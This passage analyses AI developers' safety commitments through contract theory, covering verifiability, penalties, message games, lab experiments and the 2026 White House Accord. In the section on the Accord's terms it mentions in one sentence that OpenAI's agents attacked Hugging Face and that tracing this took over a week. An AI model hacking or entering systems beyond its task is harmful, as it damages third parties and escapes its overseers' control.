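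Being able to prove a breach does little to deter it if the penalty is too small. Before the financial crisis, contracts for private equity takeovers generally barred the seller from asking a court to force the buyer to complete. A buyer that walked away owed only a fee of about 3 per cent of the deal's value. *Broken Promises* (2013) found that the size of this fee, and whether a court could order completion, drove buyers' decisions to renege. It is easy to prove whether a buyer completed a deal, so *p* was high and *q* low in the earlier penalty formula, but *F* was too small. Average fees were significantly larger after the crisis.

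Signed contracts show which terms the parties used, but not which other terms a court could have enforced. A term may be missing because a court couldn't verify it, but also because the parties trusted each other, wanted to avoid the work of drafting it, or deliberately left out something they could have proved. Kaplan and Stromberg's sample also may not be representative, since it comes from venture capital firms they had a relationship with and believe were better than average. Comparisons between contracts are more informative when the task or the court makes verification harder for some parties than for others.

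### Research that nobody can specify in advance

In biotechnology, a drug company typically pays a smaller firm to do research, and worries that the firm's scientists will spend the money on other projects or on questions of purely academic interest. Lerner and Malmendier (2008), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, found that the research firms' patents cited about twice as much unpatented work, mostly scientific articles, as the patents of the companies that paid them. The typical research firm had also entered four other research agreements in the previous three years.

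The contract can list the experiments if the parties have a particular drug candidate in mind. Otherwise, the drug company may see that the scientists have drifted without being able to prove it. Lerner and Malmendier show that the company can then protect itself with a right to end the project and take over the intellectual property, including rights to the side discoveries.

In a made-up example, a drug company spends 8 on research. If the scientists concentrate on the agreed drug, it is worth 20 to the company, and the side discoveries are worth 2 to the scientists. If they drift, the drug is worth 10 and the side discoveries 6. If a court could enforce a contract requiring them to concentrate on the drug, the company would make 12. A simple contract that leaves the research unspecified would let them drift, and the company would make 2.

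Now suppose the company may either pay a further 4 to continue the project, or end it and take over all the rights. On its own, it could realise half of the drug's value and 30 per cent of the side discoveries' value.

| | Company continues | Company ends the project | What the scientists get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientists concentrate** | 20 − 4 = 16 | 10 + 0.6 = 10.6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| **Scientists drift** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 | 0 |

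The company continues if the scientists concentrate and ends the project if they drift, so they concentrate. The company then makes 8 after its initial spending. The further payment has to be between 3.2 and 9.4, because the company would continue even with scientists who had drifted if it were lower, and would end even a good project if it were higher. The court only has to establish whether the company ended the project. But the company makes 4 less than it would if the research were verifiable, so it should use this arrangement only when it has to.

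Lerner and Malmendier looked for this pattern in 580 agreements signed between 1980 and 2001. They measured verifiability by whether an agreement named a specific product candidate, and 37 per cent clearly did not. Of the agreements that specified no product, 15 per cent gave the drug company both an unconditional right to end the project and broad rights to the intellectual property, compared with 9 per cent of the others. With statistical controls, the odds of an agreement containing this combination were 97 per cent higher when it specified no product. The result held among agreements signed by the same drug company, so it does not simply reflect the habits of particular companies.

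The difference is in the predicted direction, but 85 per cent of the agreements without a specified product did not use the combination. Lerner and Malmendier note that their sample overrepresents large, listed research firms. When a research firm has enough cash to pay the drug company if the project ends, their model no longer predicts a link between verifiability and this type of contract. Even so, the theory explains the difference between the two groups much better than it explains the typical contract in either group.

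Another of their results supports the theory more strongly. Rights to end the project, counted without the property rights, were not significantly more common for unspecified research. If drug companies had only wanted a way out of risky projects, the right to leave would have been enough. The transfer of property matters because it penalizes scientists who drift to other work.

### Weak courts

The quality of the courts varies between countries, and investors cannot change it. *Transaction Structures in the Developing World* (Lerner and Schoar, 2004) compares 210 investments that 28 private equity groups made in 30 developing countries between 1987 and 2003 with US venture capital deals, most of which use convertible preferred stock. These shares give the investor a prior claim on the company's money and can be exchanged for ordinary ("common") stock.

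| Feature | US deals | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible preferred stock | Nearly 80% | 21% |
| Common stock | A little over 10% | 54% |
| Protection if the company later sells shares more cheaply | 95% | 27% |
| Founders earn their shares over time | About 40% | 5% |

Developing countries differ from the United States in many ways besides their courts, so comparisons among developing countries are better evidence of how courts affect contracts. Preferred stock and detailed protections were more common in countries with an English legal tradition. Where the rule of law was weaker, investors were more likely to own a majority of the company. In interviews, investors said they cared much more about a controlling stake in countries with poor property rights, especially when a company was in trouble.

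Lerner and Schoar also checked whether the investors had brought their usual contracts from home. Groups based in the United States and Britain used American terms somewhat more often than other groups, but they adjusted many of those terms to local conditions. The pattern remained when Lerner and Schoar left out countries whose laws restricted the choice of securities.

*Does Legal Enforcement Affect Financial Transactions?* (2005), the published version of the study, reports higher valuations and returns in countries with strong enforcement, and concludes that private solutions such as majority ownership only partly make up for weak courts. Countries with better courts may also have better companies, although Lerner and Schoar controlled for income per head, industry and type of deal.

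In *How Do Legal Differences and Learning Affect Financial Contracts*, Kaplan, Martel and Strömberg studied venture capital deals in 23 countries outside the United States and reached a different conclusion. Contracts differed between legal systems, but experienced investors used American-style terms everywhere. Once they accounted for investors' sophistication, the legal system made no significant difference in most of their tests. Investors who used American-style contracts also failed significantly less often. This suggests that many investors used simpler contracts because they had not yet learned to write better ones.

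Both studies may be right. Lerner and Schoar note that the other study covers higher-income European countries, whose courts may be good enough to let investors experiment. If so, court quality limits contracts mainly where courts are poor, and experience matters more once courts are adequate. Lerner and Schoar also suggest that some of those investors may have written terms that will prove very hard to enforce.

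### Other reasons for leaving terms open

Drafting costs could explain many gaps in contracts, whether or not courts could verify the missing terms. In *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, Crocker and Reynolds (1993) argue that a more complete contract gives the parties fewer chances to exploit each other later but takes more resources to write. They tested this on the pricing terms in Air Force engine contracts and concluded that the parties chose the degree of completeness that kept the total cost down.

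Reynolds's doctoral thesis, *Relational Contract* (1989), describes an earlier version of the test. He took 44 observations from the 13 contracts under which the Air Force bought two interchangeable engines from two manufacturers, and ranked the pricing terms by how much they settled at the start. A firm fixed price settled the most. Looser contracts either set only a ceiling and left the final price for later, or split any cost overrun between the two sides. In a contract that splits overruns, for example, the two sides might agree on a target cost of $100,000, a profit of $15,000 and a ceiling of $125,000, with the manufacturer bearing 40 per cent of any overrun. If the engine costs $110,000, the manufacturer's profit falls to $11,000 and the Air Force pays $121,000. The price reaches the ceiling when the cost reaches about $116,670, and the manufacturer bears any cost beyond that.

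Contracts were looser when delivery was further away and when the technology was less certain. Reynolds measured that uncertainty by the number of proposed engineering changes. Contracts were tighter when the manufacturer had a worse record in litigated disputes. The results held under three statistical methods, but the evidence is thin. Twelve of the 13 contracts were with one manufacturer, and about a dozen of the 44 observations date from the same quarter of 1984, so the observations are hardly independent.

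The engine contracts provide little evidence about whether contracts leave out what courts cannot verify. The Air Force could eventually establish what an engine cost, but neither side could predict the cost several years ahead.

Lawyers also copy terms from earlier contracts. The law professors Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott, in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), studied a clause in government bonds that promises to rank them equally with the government's other debts. Lawyers kept including it although many could not explain its purpose, even after a court interpreted it in a way that alarmed borrowers. Since clauses can survive through copying, the presence of one does not prove that the parties considered it useful or enforceable. Kaplan and Stromberg also found signs of habit. The use of explicit targets varied significantly among venture capital firms and was less common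 in California, even after they controlled for the type of company.

Bargaining power is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Founders who had already built a successful company were less likely to give their investors voting control. Investors may have had less need to monitor people with a good record, but these founders could also have gone to other investors. Lerner and Malmendier have the same problem, because a research firm without a specific product may be too weak to refuse harsh terms. But the link between unspecified research and the predicted contract was clearest among firms that had gone public with prestigious investment banks, and those firms presumably had more bargaining power. Lerner and Malmendier admit that they cannot rule out this explanation because they cannot observe bargaining power directly.

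Of the three predictions, the evidence is strongest that control passes to another party in response to verifiable signals, because the venture capital contracts contain many such terms. The prediction that people use decision rights when they cannot specify a task has reasonable support, mainly from the biotechnology agreements. It is less clear how many gaps in ordinary contracts are due to unverifiable facts, since drafting costs, habit and bargaining power would also produce gaps.

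### From partners to rivals

None of these studies covers AI developers, so what follows is inference. Biotechnology alliances are the closest parallel, because in both fields research is uncertain and researchers can divert resources without leaving clear proof. A developer could log capability research as safety work, much as a biotechnology firm could charge its own projects to its partner's budget.

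The remedy is harder for AI developers to copy. A drug company supplies money and can market the drug, the research firm supplies the science, and each loses something when the other leaves. Rival developers do not finance each other and have no joint project that one of them could take over. They can, however, give each other a right to leave the pact. In the earlier game, a developer that notices in time that its rival is racing can leave the pact and race too. The rival then gets 5, not the 14 it hoped for or the 10 it would have had by complying. No adjudicator has to find a breach, but the developer must notice it before the rival has secured its lead, and developers can see very little of each other's training.

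The developers could post deposits and let a party that leaves the pact claim its rival's, but large deposits would invite abuse. A developer that left a working pact would get 5 plus its rival's deposit, so a deposit above 5 would make it profitable to abandon a rival that had complied. In the biotechnology contracts, the drug company is similarly tempted to seize the research firm's property, and the limit on the continuation payment restrains that temptation.

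Private equity investors in countries with weak courts can buy a majority of the company. Developers that intend to remain competitors cannot buy control of each other, and a developer with votes on its rival's board would have an interest in slowing the rival down. Decision rights in a pact would therefore have to go to someone neutral, such as an expert panel, whose power could be limited as in venture capital contracts. Developers would control their own releases in normal times, and the panel could delay a release only after a verifiable event, such as a developer's failure to hand over its test logs by a fixed date.

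The engine contracts suggest that developers will find it hard to agree on how detailed the pact should be. Their technology changes quickly, which favours loose terms, but they may want tight ones because they distrust each other. As a compromise modelled on the Air Force's ceiling prices, a pact could set a firm upper limit on the size of training runs and a fixed date for negotiating the exact limit. If the talks failed, the upper limit would still apply.

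## Do the agreements AI developers have made so far fit the prediction?

The investors and drug companies in the last section tied payments to provable events and gave someone the right to decide the rest. AI developers have made several safety promises since 2018, but hardly any are pacts. Usually a developer made its promise to a government or published its own policy, and its rivals owed it nothing in return.

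| Instrument | Who made the promise, and to whom | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | OpenAI, to any rival that meets its conditions | OpenAI |
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies, to the US government | Nobody in particular |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023, rewritten in 2026) | Anthropic, to the public | Anthropic |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies, to the governments that hosted a summit | Each company |
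| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | Six companies, in a document that President Trump also signed | Each company, with help from an outside auditor |

None of the five agreements sets a penalty for a breach. The Accord comes closest to a pact, because competitors signed the same document on the same day. But each company's promises concern its own conduct and do not depend on what the others do. If Meta never appoints an auditor, Google has no claim against it. The only joint promise is to meet regularly and develop standards.

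Earlier in September, Amodei had called for something stronger, a full pact. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he hoped that the leading developers would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping to coordinate. The obstacles include competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from Trump. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company could address safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

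### The White House Accord, term by term

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times).

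The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. The companies met officials again on 3 December, and Channel NewsAsia (2026) reports the deadlines the White House announced afterwards. The table below combines the terms from both articles and sorts them by type, though the sorting is a matter of judgement. An *efforts clause* sets a general standard, such as "robust" controls or "reasonable safeguards", instead of requiring a specified act.

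| Term in the Accord | Type | What the December meeting added |
|---|---|---|
| Develop technology safely and in a way that builds trust | Unverifiable aim | Nothing |
| Implement robust controls to monitor models | Efforts clause | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Outcome, sometimes verifiable | The announced process should cover this |
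| Empower an internal team to check the controls | Verifiable act, apart from "empower" | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Verifiable act, apart from "independent" | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Designate an independent board committee | Verifiable act, apart from "independent" | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Meet regularly to establish standards | Verifiable act | Nothing |

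Four of the seven terms mainly concern acts that an outsider could check from a contract, a staff list or the minutes of a meeting, which fits the prediction. The term on hacking is verifiable only when somebody detects the break-in and traces it, which took OpenAI more than a week after its agents attacked Hugging Face. No term uses a proxy measure, such as a limit on training compute or on perplexity.

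The Accord's wording is weaker than the list suggests. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, it is assessed by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's wording on the four layers of controls and audits is "we believe each company should implement" them. The negotiator says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", since nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The negotiator finds "will" only in the sentence about regular meetings.

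This reading is slightly too harsh, because the Accord also says that the companies "are committed to doing this". Still, the comparison with CFIUS supports the theory. CFIUS has to enforce its agreements, and the law requires their terms to be verifiable. The companies expect no enforcement, and they used the word "should" in the Accord.

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord imposes no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. The government has not appointed a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding in any way, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding", as reported in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

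Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step and sees it as a path towards self-regulation. Existing consumer law may still offer one route to court. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so it would look for a statement that turned out to be false. "We believe each company should hire an independent auditor" is much harder to disprove than "We hired an independent auditor in December." A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to soften the terms that outsiders could check most easily.

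The December deadlines make several terms firmer. Without a deadline, a company that has promised to hire an auditor can always say that it is still looking, but if it has none on 1 January 2027, it has missed the date. The terms still require little, however. A developer could hire an auditor on the last day of the year and show it very little, and a developer that sets its own minimum standards can easily meet them.

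The board committee fits the theory poorly. The companies agreed to hire an auditor but will only "aim to" have the committee meet. Verifiability doesn't explain the difference, because minutes would prove that the committee met just as well as a contract would prove that a company had hired an auditor. Perhaps the executives did not want to speak for directors who are supposed to be independent of them, or perhaps the lawyers were cautious.

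### Earlier promises to governments

The 2023 White House commitments were also voluntary, and Homeland Security News Wire considers them more detailed than the Accord. Seven companies made them in July and nine more joined later. Some terms named acts that outsiders could look for, such as publishing reports on the capabilities and limits of each important new model, or creating ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. Others were efforts clauses, in which the companies promised to prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society and to invest in cybersecurity to protect their model weights, without saying how much or to what standard.

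At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025, and outsiders could check whether it had met that deadline. The framework had to set out thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

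Under this last promise, which sounds like the strictest in any of the five instruments, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. If a threshold is a score on a named test, an assessor with the test logs can check whether the model reached it. If it is "a significant increase in the risk of a biological attack", the company has a great deal of room to interpret it. Two developers could release equally dangerous models, and only the one with the more precise threshold could be shown to have broken its promise. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment therefore has a reason to write a vague threshold.

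### Promises to give way or pause

Of the five promises, only the one in OpenAI's charter is directed at a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

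An adjudicator could probably tell whether OpenAI had started to assist a rival, but would have much more trouble telling whether the conditions for doing so had been met. Records can show what a forecaster believed but not whether the true chance was 40 or 60 per cent, and every developer claims to be safety-conscious. Since OpenAI judges the conditions itself, it can keep competing without clearly breaking its promise. It was more careful in a contract with money at stake. In October 2025 it agreed with Microsoft that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that it had reached AGI.

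Contract theorists would call the charter clause a very incomplete contract. It sets a general direction but leaves everything the parties might dispute to be decided later. It also doesn't yet have a second party. A rival could not rely on it when deciding how fast to work.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rewritten policy relies on two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

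This change appears to fit contract theory's prediction in one respect, because documents are easier to check than the adequacy of safeguards. But the new condition is harder to check than the old one, because whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends on its rivals' unreleased models, which it cannot see. Even an assessor working inside Anthropic could not determine this from the company's own records.

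The loss from holding back alone explains the change better. In the game from the first section, a developer that holds back while its rival races gets 2 instead of the 5 it would get by racing too, even if everyone can see exactly what it is doing. A unilateral promise to pause exposes a developer to that loss, which it can escape by rewriting its policy without anyone else's consent. In a pact, the rival's promise would reduce the loss from holding back, and the rival would have to consent to any new terms.

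### Did developers keep the promises that outsiders could check?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and gave credit for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for model-weight security was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

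A low score on the promise that was hardest to check doesn't establish that companies neglected it, because the study counts only public evidence. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose how would score low. Suppose that 12 of the 16 companies keep a promise to publish reports, and 12 keep a promise to secure their weights. If the public can confirm that 11 published reports, but only three disclose enough about their security to earn credit, the scores would be 69 and 19 per cent, although compliance was the same. The real scores are therefore better evidence of which promises the public can confirm than of which ones the companies kept.

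The Seoul commitments allow a cleaner test, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. In its March 2025 edition, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted published policies from 12 of the 20 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. Nine of the other 17 had therefore followed, which is a modest result for a promise that was easy to keep and easy to check.

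The frameworks themselves fared worse. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and gave them scores of 8 to 35 per cent. The scores show that a company could keep the part of its promise that outsiders could check with a document that experts considered weak. They do not measure compliance, since the companies never promised to meet all 65 criteria.

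xAI published only a draft before the Paris summit and said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the new version in August. Because the promise had a date, anyone could establish the breach, so *p* was close to 1 and *q* close to 0, but *F* was nearly zero.

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a full safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them, and had earlier explained that the March version was an "experimental" release. The dispute was partly about which release counted, and a better definition in the commitments could have settled that.

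A more encouraging example came in September 2026, when, according to ABC News, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI signed its agreements two months later.

Developers seem to keep checkable promises somewhat more often than other promises, but the evidence is weak. The one large study of compliance cannot separate keeping a promise from disclosing that it was kept, and nearly half the companies that still had to publish a Seoul framework were late.

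### Why promise checkable acts if no court will enforce them?

The theory in the first section concerns terms that an adjudicator enforces. Most of these agreements have no adjudicator, so developers could have filled them with unverifiable aims at no legal risk. Reputation may be one reason they did not. Customers, investors and employees can punish a company for breaking a commitment only if they can tell that it did.

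Developers may also be preparing for regulation. The Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that expects this has reason to promise things a regulator could later check, preferably things it already does, because its own practice may then become the legal standard. A rival without an audit programme, for example, would then have to build one.

A third explanation is that the checkable acts are cheap for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which can easily pay for an auditor and a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and a company can do all of this without slowing down.

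The penalty formula helps separate the effect of a promise's cost from the effect of how easily it can be checked. Let *F* now stand for the reputation a company loses when the public believes it has broken a promise. The table uses invented numbers to show the smallest *F* that would make keeping each promise worthwhile. The costly promise is to hold back, which costs 4 as before, and the cheap one costs 0.1.

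| | Easy to check (*p* = 0.95, *q* = 0) | Hard to check (*p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap promise** | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Costly promise** | 4.2 | 40 |

If a company stands to lose 2, it will keep both undemanding promises and break both demanding ones, however easy they are to check. If it stands to lose 0.5, it will keep only the undemanding promise that is easy to check. If it stands to lose 10, it will break only the demanding promise that is hard to check. The terms agreed so far come almost entirely from two corners of the table: undemanding acts that are easy to check and demanding restraint that is hard to check. We would expect developers to keep the first kind and abandon or evade the second whether a promise's demands or its checkability matters more, so we can't tell from the record which does.

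A promise that is burdensome to keep but easy to check would distinguish the two. A ban on training runs above a stated size before a stated date would qualify if inspectors could read the job logs, but none of the five instruments contains anything like it. Giving outside evaluators access comes closest, because the developer risks exposing its secrets and outsiders can confirm that the evaluators are there.

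## Can facts that only the developers know be made enforceable by asking them?

The most demanding promises that developers have made so far are hard for outsiders to check. Economists have proposed a way to enforce such promises without inspections, called a *message game*. The parties report what they both know to an adjudicator, and their contract sets payments so that no party gains by lying. Even if the adjudicator cannot establish whether a developer broke a cap on training runs, they can establish what each developer reported, so the contract can attach penalties to the reports.

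Suppose the adjudicator asks two developers whether one of them broke the cap, and fines both heavily if their answers differ. This does not reliably reveal a breach, because each developer gives whatever answer it expects from the other. They may both tell the truth, but they may just as well both deny the breach, and the adjudicator could not distinguish their answers from those of two innocent developers. A message game is reliable only if it has no equilibrium in which the parties lie.

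### Maskin's condition

In the 1970s, the economist Eric Maskin worked out when a single round of reports can make such facts enforceable. The parties start with a rule that assigns the outcome they want to each possible state of the world. If the rule picks an outcome in one state, and no party ranks that outcome lower against any alternative in a second state, Maskin's condition requires the rule to pick it in the second state too.

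The reason is that in an equilibrium, nobody can get a better outcome by changing only their own report. If a set of reports is an equilibrium in one state, and nobody ranks its outcome lower in the other state, then nobody gains by changing their report there either. The same reports are therefore an equilibrium in both states, so the adjudicator cannot use them to tell the states apart.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that violates the condition. A buyer and a seller trade an item that is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both can see the quality, but a court cannot. They want the price to equal the item's value, so a low-quality item should sell for 10. But if the quality is high, a price of 10 is even better for the buyer and just as good for the seller. Since neither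 ranks it lower than before, a single round of reports cannot reliably produce a price of 14.

Penalties in a pact would usually have the same problem, because a developer that has broken the cap wants to avoid a penalty at least as much as an innocent one does.

### Adding a challenge

Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that a rule need not satisfy Maskin's condition if the parties move in stages. In settings with money or some other private good, they can implement almost any rule in at most three stages, usually even with only two parties. One party reports, the other may challenge the report, and the challenged party then chooses between options, one of which only a liar would pick.

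The buyer and the seller could sign a contract with these steps:

1. The buyer reports high or low quality. After a report of "high", the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
2. After a report of "low", the seller may accept it, in which case the buyer pays 10 and the game ends. The seller may instead challenge the report.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and receives an offer to buy the item for 6.
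4. If the buyer accepts the offer, the seller gets the 6 and also the fine of 9. If the buyer rejects it, the seller pays a fine of 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

The buyer cannot recover the fine at the last step, so only the remaining payoffs affect the choice.

| True value of the item | Buyer's payoff from accepting | Buyer's payoff from rejecting | Choice |
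|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 − 6 = 8 | 14 ÷ 2 = 7 | Accept |
| 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | Reject |

Accepting is better whenever the item is worth more than 12, so the choice reveals which of the two values is the true one.

If the quality is high and the buyer reports "low", the seller expects the buyer to accept the offer. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging, compared with 10 by not challenging. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, compared with 0 for telling the truth. If the quality is low, the seller expects the buyer to reject the offer. A challenge would then require the seller to pay 9 for an even chance of keeping an item worth 10, an expected payoff of −4, so the seller does not challenge. The buyer tells the truth in both cases, and nobody pays a fine.

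### Are unverifiable facts then harmless?

If such games work, it is unclear why contracts should leave out anything that both parties can observe. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, raised this objection to the literature on incomplete contracts, whose models usually assume that the parties cannot describe future events in advance but can foresee what those events might be worth to them. Maskin and Tirole argue that such parties can write their contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later, using a message game that gives them a reason to tell the truth. In the models they discuss, the parties then do as well as if they had been able to describe everything at the start.

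Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, explains that the theorem only compares parties who can describe the future with parties who can't. It doesn't show that they can do as well as they would if a court could verify everything. If the result of someone's effort depends partly on luck, for example, unverifiable effort remains a problem even when everyone can describe the possible results.

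The strongest objection is that the parties can *renegotiate*, or replace the agreed terms later. The seller's fine has to go to a third party, because a buyer who received it would gain by making a valid challenge fail. But just before the seller pays, the buyer and seller would both rather cancel the fine and share the money.

In the example, suppose the item is worth 14, the buyer has lied and the seller has challenged. If the buyer rejects the offer and the two split the seller's fine equally, the buyer gets 7 + 4.5 = 11.5, more than the 8 from accepting. The seller gets 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, less than the 10 from not challenging. A seller who foresees this doesn't challenge, so the buyer can lie safely.

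Segal (1999) and Hart and Moore (1999) took this objection furthest. According to Maskin, the parties in their models are free to renegotiate and face a vast number of possible states, and message games then leave them no better off than having no contract. Renegotiation can also seriously weaken contracts in simpler settings. Tirole describes a research unit that produces an innovation for a customer. If the innovation is worth 10 and the agreed price is 8, the customer can reject it as useless and then renegotiate the price down to 5. He also cites work by Che and Hausch showing that contracts can be worthless when an investment mainly benefits the other party. Much of a developer's safety work may mainly benefit other developers, since an accident at one could harm them all.

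Maskin and Tirole reply that parties who are determined not to renegotiate can find ways to bind themselves. Even if they can't, Maskin says, they can use a random fine, as long as they dislike risk. A challenger whose challenge fails would toss a coin with the other party for a large sum. The other party gains nothing on average from the toss, so it has no reason to make a valid challenge fail, but a risk-averse challenger would want to avoid it. A computer would draw the result immediately, leaving no time to renegotiate.

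This is less promising for large companies. Under logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion, a company worth 100 would dislike a coin toss to win or lose 57 as much as a certain loss of 18. For a company worth 1,000, the stakes would have to be 189 to pose the same threat. Shareholders who own many companies may not mind such a gamble.

### Slight doubt about what the other knows

The staged game also assumes that each party knows what the other knows, and knows that the other knows it. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues show that even the smallest doubt about this can make the game fail. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely, and the buyer and the seller each receive a private signal of the quality. The signals agree about 99 per cent of the time, and when they differ, the buyer's is right 99.5 per cent of the time.

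Now suppose the seller sees a high signal but the buyer reports "low". A seller who trusts the buyer to be honest will conclude that the buyer saw a low signal and that the seller's own signal was wrong, and so won't challenge the report. But a buyer who foresees this can report "low" after a high signal and save 4. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, no matter how small the doubt is.

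If the signals are slightly different, with the low one more reliable when they conflict, there can also be an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports "low" and the seller never challenges. A buyer who was challenged would infer that the quality was low and reject the offer, so a challenge would only cost the seller money. Some arbitrarily small doubt can create a bad equilibrium of this sort in any staged game whose rule breaks Maskin's condition.

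This result concerns what can happen, and it depends on the kind of doubt. A Bank of England staff paper, *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), objects that each party typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts of that kind. But the objection does not restore honest reporting in the example, because the buyer there already knows the item's value to him better than the seller does.

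### What happened in the laboratory

Businesses hardly ever use these games. To find out why, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues had 348 students at the University of Melbourne play one for money (*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, 2018). An item was worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the price was half the value the buyer reported. If the seller challenged the report, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the item for 5 more than the reported value. If the buyer accepted, the seller collected the fine. If the buyer refused, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the item. The students played 20 rounds, ten of them with perfect information about the value.

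In those ten rounds, the sellers behaved almost as the theory predicts. They challenged 93 per cent of lies and only about 4 per cent of truthful reports. Buyers who had lied nearly always accepted the offer. Lying therefore lost buyers money on average, yet they lied in 30.8 per cent of cases where the item was worth 70. In the last four rounds they still lied about a quarter of the time.

This version of the game let sellers challenge truthful reports, and many buyers feared that they would. In a follow-up experiment, 90 participants also earned money for stating their expectations accurately. Sellers challenged 9.1 per cent of truthful reports of 70, but buyers expected them to challenge 30.4 per cent. Sellers challenged 85.0 per cent of lies, but buyers expected only 58.7 per cent. The table shows what a buyer with an item worth 70 would earn, calculated from these averages.

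| Buyer's report | Average earnings at the actual challenge rates | Average earnings at the rates buyers expected |
|---|---|---|
| The truth (70) | 29.5 | 16.8 |
| A lie (20) | 26.0 | 36.5 |

Most of the buyers who told the truth expected to earn less by doing so. Apparently they were honest mainly because they disliked lying, not because of the fines. When the experimenters stopped sellers from challenging high reports, far fewer buyers lied. A pact should therefore not let a rival challenge a confession.

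Buyers lied more often when their signals could be wrong. Those with a high signal lied in 45.9 per cent of cases when the signals were 95 per cent accurate and in 52.2 per cent when they were 90 per cent accurate. They lied about as often at 99 per cent accuracy as at 95 per cent.

Anger is another problem. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke people to retaliate even against legitimate challenges. A buyer whom the seller has caught lying may refuse the offer, giving up money to make the seller lose money too. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues report estimates, based on data from an earlier version of that study, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), that participants would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money. The Melbourne experiment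 was designed to make retaliation cost more, at 60 cents per dollar destroyed.

Revenge costs the buyer far less in the example with values of 14 and 10. A buyer who has lied loses only 1 by refusing the offer, while the seller's payoff falls from 15 to −2, so the buyer gives up about 6 cents for each dollar the seller loses. A seller who thinks the chance of such a refusal is more than 29 per cent does better to let the lie pass.

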